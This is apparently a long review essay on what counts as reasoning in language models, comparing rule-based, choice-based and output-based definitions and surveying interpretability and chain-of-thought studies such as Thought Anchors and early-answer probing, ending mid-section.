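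Logicians use "valid" more narrowly, for arguments whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose a system has the rule "if A causes B, and B has happened, conclude A". It knows that rain makes the street wet, sees a wet street, and concludes that it has rained. A logician would call this invalid, because a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Lawrence and Maasch would call it valid, because the system applied its own rule exactly, but unsound, because the rule is false. They accept this consequence for moral questions in particular, where two people with conflicting principles can reason validly and reach opposite verdicts.

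Lawrence and Maasch write that a reasoning process would still be valid if the selector picked rules at random, worked against the reasoner, or always returned the rule that changes nothing. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that rationality permits a correct piece of reasoning without requiring it. For example, someone who believes that it is Tuesday may infer that it is Tuesday or Wednesday, but doesn't have to.

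The two definitions therefore disagree about a system that picks its rules blindly. Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, all of its attempts are equally valid reasoning, as long as it applies each rule exactly. Under the choice definition, it lacks the skill of finding the rare useful sequence.

Some researchers instead define reasoning as a form of search. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) traces this idea to John Locke, who described the mind searching for intermediate ideas to connect two that it cannot compare directly. Lawrence and Maasch reply that search often helps a reasoner but isn't necessary, because a program with only one applicable rule at each step has nothing to search for. They quote Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1983 that a theorem prover working forward from its axioms can be seen either as searching for a route to the theorem or as reasoning its way there. He associated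 search with discovery and reasoning with proof. The choice definition covers both activities, with discovery happening through selection.

### A poor rule applied exactly and a good rule applied loosely

A coat costs 80 euros and the shop offers 25 percent off. One model subtracts 25 from 80 and answers 55 euros. The subtraction is correct, but it treats the percentage as an amount in euros. A second model correctly chooses to multiply the price by 0.75, but it approximates the result, perhaps by blending the answers to similar multiplications it has seen, and gets 61 instead of 60.

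In Lawrence and Maasch's view, the first model reasons validly but unsoundly, and the second doesn't reason in this step, even though its answer is much closer to the correct one. Under the choice definition, both models reason and each makes one mistake, the first in selection and the second in application.

Each view has a practical point in its favour. A calculator would fix all of the second model's errors and none of the first's, which suggests that the second had already done the harder part. But anyone who knows the first model's rule can predict every wrong answer and correct the rule once, while the second model's errors might follow no pattern that anyone could find. Lawrence and Maasch make the related claim that a system's rules are the explanation of its conclusions.

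An unsound step can still give the right answer, as when the coat costs 100 euros and the first model's false rule gives 75. A sound step can also be a poor choice. A model that works out 80 + 25 = 105 has applied a true rule to the correct numbers, but the result doesn't help the customer.

### Reasoning zombies

Lawrence and Maasch call a system a reasoning zombie if it outwardly behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that validity requires. They adapt the name from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose zombies behave like conscious beings but experience nothing. A reasoning zombie might write out a correct calculation for the coat while taking the answer from memory.

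A perfect reasoning zombie, which would behave exactly like a reasoner in all circumstances, remains hypothetical. Lawrence and Maasch argue that imperfect ones already exist and that researchers can often tell them apart from reasoners. For example, a zombie that has memorised the answer for an 80-euro coat may fail when the price is 83.60 euros. It lacks a reasoning mechanism, which researchers can also look for inside the system.

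Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitation and reasoning are compatible. In their view, a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour by imitating people who think out loud and by testing and revising the lines of thought it produces. Because this solves new problems, they count it as reasoning, though a brittle form that lacks common sense and grounding in the world. Lawrence and Maasch could accept nearly all of this description and still not call it reasoning, since nothing in it ensures that the model applies any rule exactly.

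They accept that zombies are good enough for some purposes, but want guarantees of validity for medicine, policing and other high-stakes uses, because benchmarks cover few of the unusual cases in which a system might fail. They also argue that any field that needs correct results needs validity, since soundness requires it. That argument is weaker, because the 100-euro coat shows that a correct answer need not come from a sound step. A better reason to want validity is that a rule applied exactly will work the same way in untested cases.

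The paper appeared at the ICML conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, which no longer mentions zombies. This version keeps the core theses.

### Whether neural networks can apply rules exactly

The most obvious objection is that neural networks do not apply rules exactly. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) found that transformers did addition by relying on similar sums from their training, so they could not extend the skill to longer numbers. As a remedy, it explored training a model to recite the rule it was using at every step and update the intermediate results. Models have become far more accurate since then, but one that multiplies correctly 999 times in 1,000 is still not exact.

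Lawrence and Maasch largely accept the facts behind this objection. They cite *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), which argues that deduction leaves no room for errors and that modern AI systems, unlike classical rule-based programs, are not guaranteed to avoid them. Lawrence and Maasch conclude that if a model applies its rules only roughly, researchers and marketing departments should stop calling the process reasoning.

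They add that exactness does not exclude uncertainty. The running average for the bus is a rule about an uncertain quantity, but the system can apply it exactly. Similarly, a rule for rounding to the nearest ten gives approximate results, but a model either follows it or doesn't. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) develops a rule-based account of this kind. To answer whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, a person or a model chains together rules learned separately, without having seen examples that involve both Greek philosophers and kitchen appliances. The chain is sound if the learned rules hold for the kinds of situation that arise in it.

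This reply does not help if a network's knowledge is not made of rules. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that the rules used in early AI were too brittle to work outside narrow domains. It recommends testing language models on how they learn a complex network of constructions, the patterns that make up a language. Lawrence and Maasch allow rules to have exceptions and allow a system to revise its rules as it learns, but they still require it to apply a definite rule at each step.

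A network can also leave the exact application of rules to another program. At an ICLR workshop in 2026, Lawrence and Maasch gave the example of a network that writes a program and lets a compiler handle the exact execution. Similarly, when a model proposes proof steps and Lean checks them, the combined system meets the standard of exactness, even if the model found the steps by an inexact method. The model then serves mainly as the selector, which can work in any way. On this reading, the achievement in a Lean-checked AI proof lies almost entirely in selecting the steps, which Lawrence and Maasch place outside reasoning.

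### Finding the rule before checking it

Nobody can check whether a model applies a rule exactly without knowing which rule it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) brings an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to bear on language models. Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers of 57 or more, and asked what makes it true that this person means addition by "plus". The person might instead mean "quus":

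x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If a model correctly answered all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, the results would fit addition and quus equally well. If it then answered 5 to 68 + 57, it could be an adder that had made a mistake or a system that had followed quus exactly. Lawrence and Maasch's definition would count only the second as reasoning. The coat example has the same problem, since the model that answered 61 might have exactly followed some odd rule for multiplying.

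In a checklist for papers on reasoning, Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to state where a system's rules come from, whether it provably obtains each new belief by applying them exactly, and, if there is no proof, what their hypothesis is. Researchers can answer these questions for a program with written rules. For neural networks, Lawrence and Maasch's workshop poster lists as open questions whether the weights can store rules, how to find those rules, and which mechanisms would ensure that the network applies them exactly.

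Later experiments narrow the possibilities by studying a model's internals. To compute quus, a network must detect whether a number is 57 or more, which a plain adder doesn't need to do. Finding no such mechanism would be evidence for addition, although a sceptic could invent a stranger rule that fits the new evidence too. The practical course is to name a rule in advance and test the model against it and its most plausible rivals.

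### Programs that always answer "4"

Like the choice definition, this one has the problem that rules can be invented to fit any answer. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of the problem, that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule". Lawrence and Maasch accept trivial cases. In one of their examples, a program that answers "4" to every question reasons validly because it applies its only rule exactly, although it is useless for arithmetic.

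Another of their examples is a text generator that counts how often each word follows another in a collection of text and always writes the most frequent next word. If "coffee" follows "hot" 30 times and "water" follows it 20 times, the program writes "coffee" after "hot". Lawrence and Maasch count this as valid reasoning even if the text is false, and they describe language models as a more complex form of the same next-token prediction. A model's made-up facts could then be valid conclusions under the rules of prediction.

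They answer that fitting the formal definition "is not necessarily meaningful in itself". Researchers have to say which rules matter for a given use and whether those rules are sound for it, and the checklist includes showing a useful process that goes beyond ordinary machine-learning inference. This advice is reasonable, but it means the definition alone cannot identify zombies. Two researchers could judge the same run differently, with one applying the rules of arithmetic and calling the model a zombie, and the other applying the rules of token prediction and calling the run valid.

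The choice definition excludes the trivial programs more easily, because it requires real alternatives. The program that always answers "4" has only one rule, and the word counter applies the same rule to whichever word came last.

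## Reasoning as helpful intermediate text, and the case against the word

Many engineers define reasoning as the text a model writes between the question and the answer, provided that the text makes the answer better. This is simpler than the choice definition and the exact-rule definition, which both concern what happens inside a model. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind illustrated the engineers' definition in *LLM Reasoning* (2025), a lecture at Stanford. Asked to join the last letters of "artificial intelligence", a model can reply "le", which Zhou labels "no reasoning". If it first writes that the last letters are "l" and "e", and then replies "le", Zhou labels that "reasoning".

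The blog post *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025) equates reasoning with more tokens plus better performance, and adds that "nothing more is promised."

### Adding up the routes to an answer

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, a survey, give this view a formula, which they credit to Phan and colleagues:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | r, x), summed over every possible intermediate text r

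Here x is the question and y is an answer. The first factor is the probability that the model writes the text r, and the second is the probability that it then answers y.

One of Zhou's examples shows how the sum works. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model writes one of three texts and always gives that text's result as its answer. The most likely text, with a probability of 0.4, sets up 2 × (16 − 4 − 3) correctly but miscalculates it as 26. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and reach 18. Summing over the texts gives 18 a probability of 0.6, so it is the most likely answer even though the most likely text reaches 26. Zhou therefore recommends self-consistency, which means sampling many responses and taking the most common answer.

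The formula is a rule of probability, and it holds for any program that writes something before it answers, even if it writes random letters. The definition gets its content from the condition that the text helps. If y* is the right answer and p₀ is the model's probability of giving it without any intermediate text, the condition is

Σ p(r | x) · p(y* | r, x) > p₀(y* | x)

A model meets the condition if it gets Janet's earnings right 35 percent of the time when it answers at once and 60 percent of the time when it writes first. Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard for deductive reasoning. Each step has to follow logically from the question and the earlier steps, which is not true of the text that reached 26.

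### Why engineers like it

Anyone who can count tokens and mark answers can apply this definition, without a theory of mind or knowing what the network is doing. Raschka (2026) reproduces OpenAI's results for its two gpt-oss models on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. As the effort setting went from low to high, the models wrote more and accuracy rose.

Researchers can also measure what one text contributes. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) looks at how the text changes the model's certainty about its answer. A model that assigns equal probability to four answers has an uncertainty of two bits. If the text leaves two equally likely answers, the uncertainty falls to one bit. A misleading text can also reduce uncertainty, by leading the model to assign high probability to a wrong answer, so someone still has to check whether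 the answers are correct.

Zhou cites a theorem that he and three colleagues published in 2024, which gives a mathematical reason to expect intermediate text to help. If a network of T logic gates can solve a problem, a transformer of constant size can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to T. Without those tokens, the transformer needs enormous depth or cannot solve the problem at all. This fits the limits on single forward passes that Xu and colleagues measured with their graph puzzles.

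Zhou also argues that models can produce helpful intermediate text before anyone trains them to reason. In his example, one person has 3 apples and another has 2 more than the first, and he asks how many they have in total. A model that always picks the most likely next token replies "5 apples". Some responses that begin with a less likely token work through the problem and reach the correct answer, 8, and the model gives the final answer much higher probability in those responses. On this view, training a reasoning model mostly raises the probability of text the model could already produce.

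### Different kinds of help

Intermediate text can raise accuracy in several ways. The egg calculation might carry the number 9 from one step to the next. It might instead resemble a solution from the training data so closely that the model recalls the answer. Or it might only give the model more forward passes, in which it computes something the text doesn't contain. The output definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because the improvement from 35 to 60 percent would look the same in each.

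In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, but argue that the important question is whether the question and the text together lead logically to the solution, or whether the text merely shifts the probabilities of the next token. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so training does little to make a model write steps that a reader could follow. DeepSeek found that an early version of its R1 model mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and gave the released version extra training to reduce this.

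*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which only have to serve the final answer, from reasoning text, the meaning an English speaker finds in them. The output definition applies to the tokens. Engineers who show the text to users as an explanation assume that the two match, but *Beyond Semantics* (2025) points out that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution. Experiments that alter written steps can test this assumption case by case.

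The definition excludes text that doesn't help the model, such as a calculation written out by a reasoning zombie that has memorised the answer. But it also excludes any model that is good enough to do without the text. If a weak model needs to write down the egg calculation and a strong model does not, the same words count as reasoning only in the weak model. A model that answers the question about Lima's currency in one forward pass writes no intermediate text, so by this definition it does not reason, even if its layers compute Peru from Lima and then "sol" from Peru.

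### Højer's argument

Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, agrees that researchers use "reasoning" to describe a format of output, but thinks they should stop. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), he compares this usage with existing definitions, most of which define reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that these definitions do not fit how language models are trained, process information or generate text.

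Højer's argument starts from a Markov kernel, a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible output. A trained language model is one because its weights are fixed, so it always returns the same next-token probabilities for a given context x. Højer writes these probabilities as κ(· | x).

To write a passage, the model adds a token to the context and applies κ again. Since the context has a maximum length, the next token depends only on a finite window of text. The process is therefore a Markov chain, in which the future depends only on the present state. For example, if a model always picks the most likely token and continues "The cat" with "sat", it will write the same story whether the prompt is "The cat" or "The cat sat". The model writes a thousand-token chain of thought by applying the same function a thousand times.

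Training adjusts κ so that its probabilities match those in the training text as closely as possible. This objective does not require the model to follow the rules of logic. If the model gives the same continuation to two logically equivalent questions, Højer attributes this to a regularity in the data that κ learned. He calls such a regularity an approximate invariance and proposes two ways to measure it.

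The first measure concerns rewording. If t is a change that preserves the logic of a context, the model is approximately invariant when

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where V, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model answers the train question with 05:00 at a probability of 0.9 and 09:00 at 0.1. Someone moves the ticket price to the start of the question, and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, where a model that followed only the logic would score zero.

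For rules of inference, Højer requires that κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ whenever the rule leads from x to y. After "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining, so the match is", a model that gives "off" a probability of 0.97 has a δ of 0.03.

Even very small values of ε and δ would not persuade Højer to call the process reasoning, since he thinks they would only show that κ is stable. He prefers "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. That term has a clear definition and none of the psychological associations of "reasoning".

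### What the kernel leaves out

The description is accurate, but it fits too many systems to support the conclusion on its own. A program that read train questions and performed clock addition exactly would also be a Markov kernel, with ε and δ both equal to zero. So would Lawrence and Maasch's rule-following reasoner, if it wrote its whole state into a text of limited length. The process has no memory beyond the context, but this matters little because the context includes everything the model has written. A chess program that chooses its move from the current position is memoryless in the same sense.

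The kernel κ gives the probabilities for every context but not the method of computing them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts. No model could store a list that long, so the weights must contain a more compact way of producing the probabilities. Two networks could have identical kernels even if one does clock addition in a single step and the other adds first and then subtracts 24. The choice definition concerns this difference in method, which does not appear in κ because κ covers changes to the text and not to the activations.

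*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses the term Redescription Fallacy for the general mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability from a low-level description alone. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it can produce harmony. Arguments from such descriptions need separate evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the ability. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise accepts that engineers train models to predict tokens but denies that this description is enough to explain what the models do.

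Højer says that the kernel of a language model is implicit, which obscures its structure, but he does not claim that the network has no internal structure. He asks whether the kernel being implicit should change how we think about the computation, and he seems inclined to answer no, because the model is still optimised to produce likely tokens.

His stronger point is that training does not guarantee logic. This remains true of reasoning models, although reinforcement learning weakens his explanation for it. Rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards methods that work, including ones that are rare in the training text. But a model can still learn shortcuts, so one has to look at what trained models do.

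### The record of failures

Sceptics can draw on a large collection of failures. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey cases where models' responses depart significantly from logic, relevance or fact. They say they are not trying to settle whether models reason as people do.

The best-known case is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". Researchers attribute this to training that only predicts each word from the words before it. BERT, an older model that also uses the words that follow, did not have the problem. Models also failed to combine two facts that they knew separately. Some could find the first digit of a product but not the last, although the last is easier for a person because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being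 multiplied.

Changes in wording are closest to Højer's ε. Song and colleagues describe studies in which researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, renamed the characters in a word problem or renamed the variables in a program. Accuracy often fell even though the logic stayed the same. A system that chose only the relevant information would ignore the names.

Most of these studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. Some results were also disputed at the time. One group reported that accuracy collapsed on large versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a critic replied that the experiment's design had unfairly lowered the scores.

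Treating inconsistency as proof that a system does not reason has a further problem. Højer takes the idea of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people violate it. Their subjects changed their decisions when the same options were worded differently. If sensitivity to wording disqualified a system, it would disqualify people too. The reason for the failures matters more, and finding it requires looking inside the model.

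### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) collect evidence of internal structure and arrange it in three tiers. They write about understanding, which they take to be grasping connections, but much of their evidence bears on whether models have abstractions.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found an activation pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

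The next tier covers facts about the world, including facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations. When they changed the internal record of a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Principled understanding is at the top, where one rule replaces many memorised cases. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen.

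Internally, the network added angles. It represented each number as a position on a circle with 113 steps, so turning 55 steps and then 71 more ends at step 13. The score for a candidate answer c is the cosine of the angle between c and that end point. One circle barely separates neighbouring answers, since 14 scores 0.998 and the correct answer, 13, scores 1. The network therefore used several circles, and the numbers go around each one a different number of times. On a circle where they go around twice, 69 also scores 0.998, but on the circle where they go around once, it is almost opposite 13 and scores close to −1. When the scores from five circles are added, 13 clearly has the highest total.

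This network is a Markov kernel learned from data, and it contains a general procedure for addition, so a kernel can hold more than surface regularities. The example is limited because the network was tiny and learned a single task. Under the choice definition, the network would not count as reasoning, because it has only one abstraction.

Large models are messier, and Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general and some crude. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of the total, about 92, with separate mechanisms for its last digits. In tests of logic, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could outweigh that circuit. The model they tested was less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises included "All apples are vegetations"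 than one about apples and edible fruits.

Beckmann and Queloz attribute the model's failures to how its mechanisms compete, though a sceptic who saw only the answers might conclude that it had no grasp of logical form. They also conclude that even broadly successful behaviour is a poor reason to trust a model. Their account explains why a model can contain a sound abstraction and still fail when someone changes a name. Under the choice definition, such a model has the right abstraction but does not reliably select it.

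### Mathematics by late 2026

Models reached the front of mathematical research despite these failures. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in three dimensions. The proof passed a check in Lean. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge directed, followed in November. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof.

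These results easily satisfy the output definition. They are harder to reconcile with a strong reading of Højer, on which a model only reproduces regularities from its data, because the data contained no such proofs. He could reply that new combinations of old regularities produced the proofs, and that the kernel still offered no guarantee of correctness. That guarantee came from a series of independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes them and notes that two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. But checkers cannot find a proof, and calling the process that found it "inference" instead of "reasoning" does not explain how it succeeded.

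### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of the disagreement is about which processes deserve the name "reasoning", and no experiment can settle that. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- Does the content of a model's written steps determine its answer, or would other text help as much?
- Does a model pick out the relevant facts internally before it writes about them?
- When a model's answers fit a rule, does the model compute that rule or use shortcuts that usually agree with it?
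- Once a model has learned a rule, does it apply the rule in every case, or do other mechanisms sometimes override it?
- Does a model use one mechanism for all the tasks that need the same abstraction, or a separate mechanism for each?
- Do a model's weights contain its abstractions as separate pieces, so that researchers can remove one and leave the others working?

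## Whether written reasoning steps carry the choices

Before answering the train question, a model might write, "The price is irrelevant, so I'll add the 7 hours to 22:00." The model may have chosen the information and abstraction in this sentence by writing it, in which case a different sentence would have led to a different calculation. Or it may have chosen them earlier, in its activations, and the sentence only describes what it was going to do anyway.

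The choice definition counts a choice as reasoning whether it is written in the chain of thought or made only in the activations. The difference still matters in practice, because anyone can read a chain of thought, while finding a choice in the activations takes access to the model and a lot of work.

### Sorting written steps into kinds

Some researchers look for choices by labelling what each part of a chain of thought does. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, did this without fixing the labels in advance. They collected 44,662 chains of thought by 12 reasoning models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. They took the first three words of each sentence and kept the 5,464 openings that consisted of common words and appeared in at least 100 chains and three benchmarks. They used a small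 language model to turn each opening into a vector and a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into seven groups, which they call operators.

| Operator | Typical openings | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | starts a new operation |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | goes back to the given facts |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | states a condition to meet |
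| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | tries out a possibility |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | adds a complication |
| Backtracking | "wait no", "wait let me" | signals a possible error |

All 12 models used all seven operators. To check that the groups made sense, Lee and colleagues gave three language models each group's name, description and typical openings and had them classify 350 new passages. These three models agreed with the clustering 70 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing.

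The operators also help predict whether an attempt is correct. A small transformer given only the sequence of operators, without the words, ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem about 70 percent of the time. The models that had written the chains did barely better than chance at judging their own work. On easy problems, correct chains used the first four operators in the table more than incorrect ones did, but on hard problems this difference disappeared.

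The operators partly capture style. A program given the operators and the opening phrases could tell, 80 percent of the time, which of the 12 models had written a chain, so two models may begin a sentence differently while doing the same thing.

When a model writes "Wait, no" in its reasoning, it is rarely abandoning its approach. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine 1,294 instances of backtracking on difficult science questions. It judged that 85.4 percent rechecked a single calculation or fact and left the method unchanged, while only 1.6 percent gave up the current strategy. Under the choice definition, then, a model that backtracks is usually choosing which line to look at again, and it rarely chooses a new abstraction.

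*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from cognitive science instead. Its taxonomy has 28 elements in four groups: properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence; ways of organising knowledge, such as hierarchies; operations, such as verification; and controls over the whole process. One of these controls is strategy selection, which means choosing an approach that suits the problem. This is close to what the choice definition calls selecting an abstraction.

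They applied the taxonomy to about 192,000 chains of thought from 18 models and to 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Newell and Simon had recorded people the same way as they solved the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The models showed nearly every element of the taxonomy. They differed from people mainly in how they monitored and controlled their reasoning, and they most often began to build a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. People's reasoning became incoherent when it went wrong, but the models' incorrect chains still read smoothly, so a reader who judges a chain of thought by how sensible it sounds will miss many errors.

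Li and colleagues also tried to improve the models' choices by instructing them to follow the patterns of steps found in successful chains. On dilemmas, for example, they told a model to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, and then trace the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models lost accuracy. The gains suggest that strong models have useful procedures that they don't always select. Because the instructions partly determined which procedures the models used, the experiment is better evidence that selection limits performance than that the models select well unaided.

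### Why a label is weak evidence of a choice

A label records how an observer interprets a sentence. A judge who must choose one of seven labels will choose one whatever the model was doing when it wrote the sentence. McDermott advised giving a program's main loop a meaningless name, such as G0034. Similarly, if "Inferring" were called "group 4", the clustering would be just as good, but nobody would take it as proof of inference.

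The labels are also too coarse to show which rule the model used or which numbers it applied the rule to. A model that adds 7 hours to 22:00 and one that adds 35 hours might both write "So the answer is", and Lee and colleagues' method would give both sentences the same label.

Labels help find steps that might contain a choice. To confirm that a step does, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model continues differently.

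### Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue

*Thought Anchors* made such changes to the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek's much larger R1. The study used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

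To measure the importance of a sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just after S. They also had it continue 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote a new sentence in its place. Often the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, which reveals nothing about what S contributed, so they kept only the runs where the meaning was clearly different. Then they compared the final answers:

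importance(S) = Σ p′(a) · log(p′(a) / p(a)), summed over all final answers a

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when S is present, and p′(a) is the share when the model has written something different. If the shares are the same, the importance is zero. In an invented example, 80 percent of runs answer "19" and 20 percent answer "20" with S, but 30 percent answer "19" and 70 percent answer "20" without it. The importance is then 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.2), or about 0.84.

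GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations made up a third of all sentences, but they mattered less than sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt, or went back to an earlier step. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits but the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero. The model first noted that the number has five digits, each corresponding to four binary ones, which suggests 20. Over sentences 6 to 12, its chance of eventually getting the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 it chose to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. The remaining steps were routine. It converted the number to 419,430 and found that this takes 19 binary digits.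 It then noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and worked out that it had counted a leading zero.

An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, would have missed sentence 13. It makes calculations look most important, because the forced answer improves only when the result is nearly complete. But a calculation may have been inevitable once the model had chosen its approach. Resampling shows which sentence set the model on that path, which forced answering doesn't do because it measures only the model's progress.

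This is the pattern to expect if a model makes many of its choices of abstraction in writing. For example, "Convert to decimal first" selects a procedure, and the arithmetic applies it. The replacement sentences also fit this reading. When the model rewrote a planning sentence, the new sentence often had a different meaning, whereas a rewritten calculation was more likely to stay much the same. The model had more real alternatives at the planning sentences than at the calculations.

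The definition concerns what the model does next, so the final answer is only an indirect sign of a choice. The researchers also measured how much one sentence changes the probability of a later one. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a sentence with a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39, so the text directly shaped the next step in this case.

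They also looked for a mechanism. Some attention heads focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and paid little attention to calculations. Ablating the 512 most narrowly focused of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64 to 28 percent, while ablating other heads from the same layers cut it to 37 percent. The narrowly focused heads thus matter somewhat more, but the gap was only about four points with 256 heads ablated, and removing a quarter of a model's heads does a lot of damage whichever ones they are.

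The choice of problems limits how far these results extend. A model that solves a problem about half the time must sometimes make choices that lead to a right answer and sometimes choices that lead to a wrong one, so its chains are bound to contain decisive sentences. Chains for problems that a model nearly always solves may not contain any. Twenty chains are also a small sample, and the estimate of a sentence's importance becomes unreliable when few of the 100 rewritten sentences differ in meaning from the original.

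Kambhampati's doubt about the meaning of intermediate text applies here too, because the words "convert to decimal" might only make a familiar kind of solution more likely. We would have to examine the steps that follow to tell whether the model converts this number or only writes text that resembles a conversion.

### Answers that settle early

If written steps carry the choices, the model's answer should often change as it writes. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by making the model answer after every sentence and recording how the answer changed. The answer often changed for only a sentence or two, so the researchers also computed a smoothed record that counted only changes lasting several sentences.

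In their main model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32 percent of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The average conceals large differences between the tasks, as the smoothed figures for the same model show:

| Task | Questions where the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 |
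| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The result for tools is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that choices happen in the text. A tool is a procedure that the model applies to some input, so picking one resembles picking an abstraction. Qwen3-4B had nearly always picked a tool before it wrote any reasoning. The 856 tokens that followed did not carry the choice, even if they read like deliberation. In these cases, sceptics are right to call the chain of thought an explanation after the event. The model still made a choice, presumably within the forward pass that read the question.

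In mathematics, the answer changed on about three quarters of the questions. The larger GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, changed its answer on about 85 percent of them in both of its effort settings. This is unsurprising because a model can carry out only a few steps in one forward pass, though it may recognise the right tool at once. The paper's title therefore describes some tasks fairly and others poorly.

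Datta and colleagues consider much of the text after the model's last change of answer redundant. They trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the current answer would be the final one, and stopped the model when the probe predicted this with high confidence. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on multiple-choice and numeric questions. On harder tests, including AIME 2026 competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, between 32 and 67 percent of the tokens came after the last change.

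Text that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total is 84 euros both times, because the second total could have been different. A model that checks its answer chooses which line to examine and how. The forced answers cannot distinguish a check that confirms the answer from padding, since neither changes it.

A model's answer may also stay the same while its method changes. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of picking the answer that its later reasoning supports. It would then appear to have decided early, although it had no grounds for the answer until later.

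### Whether activations reveal which steps matter

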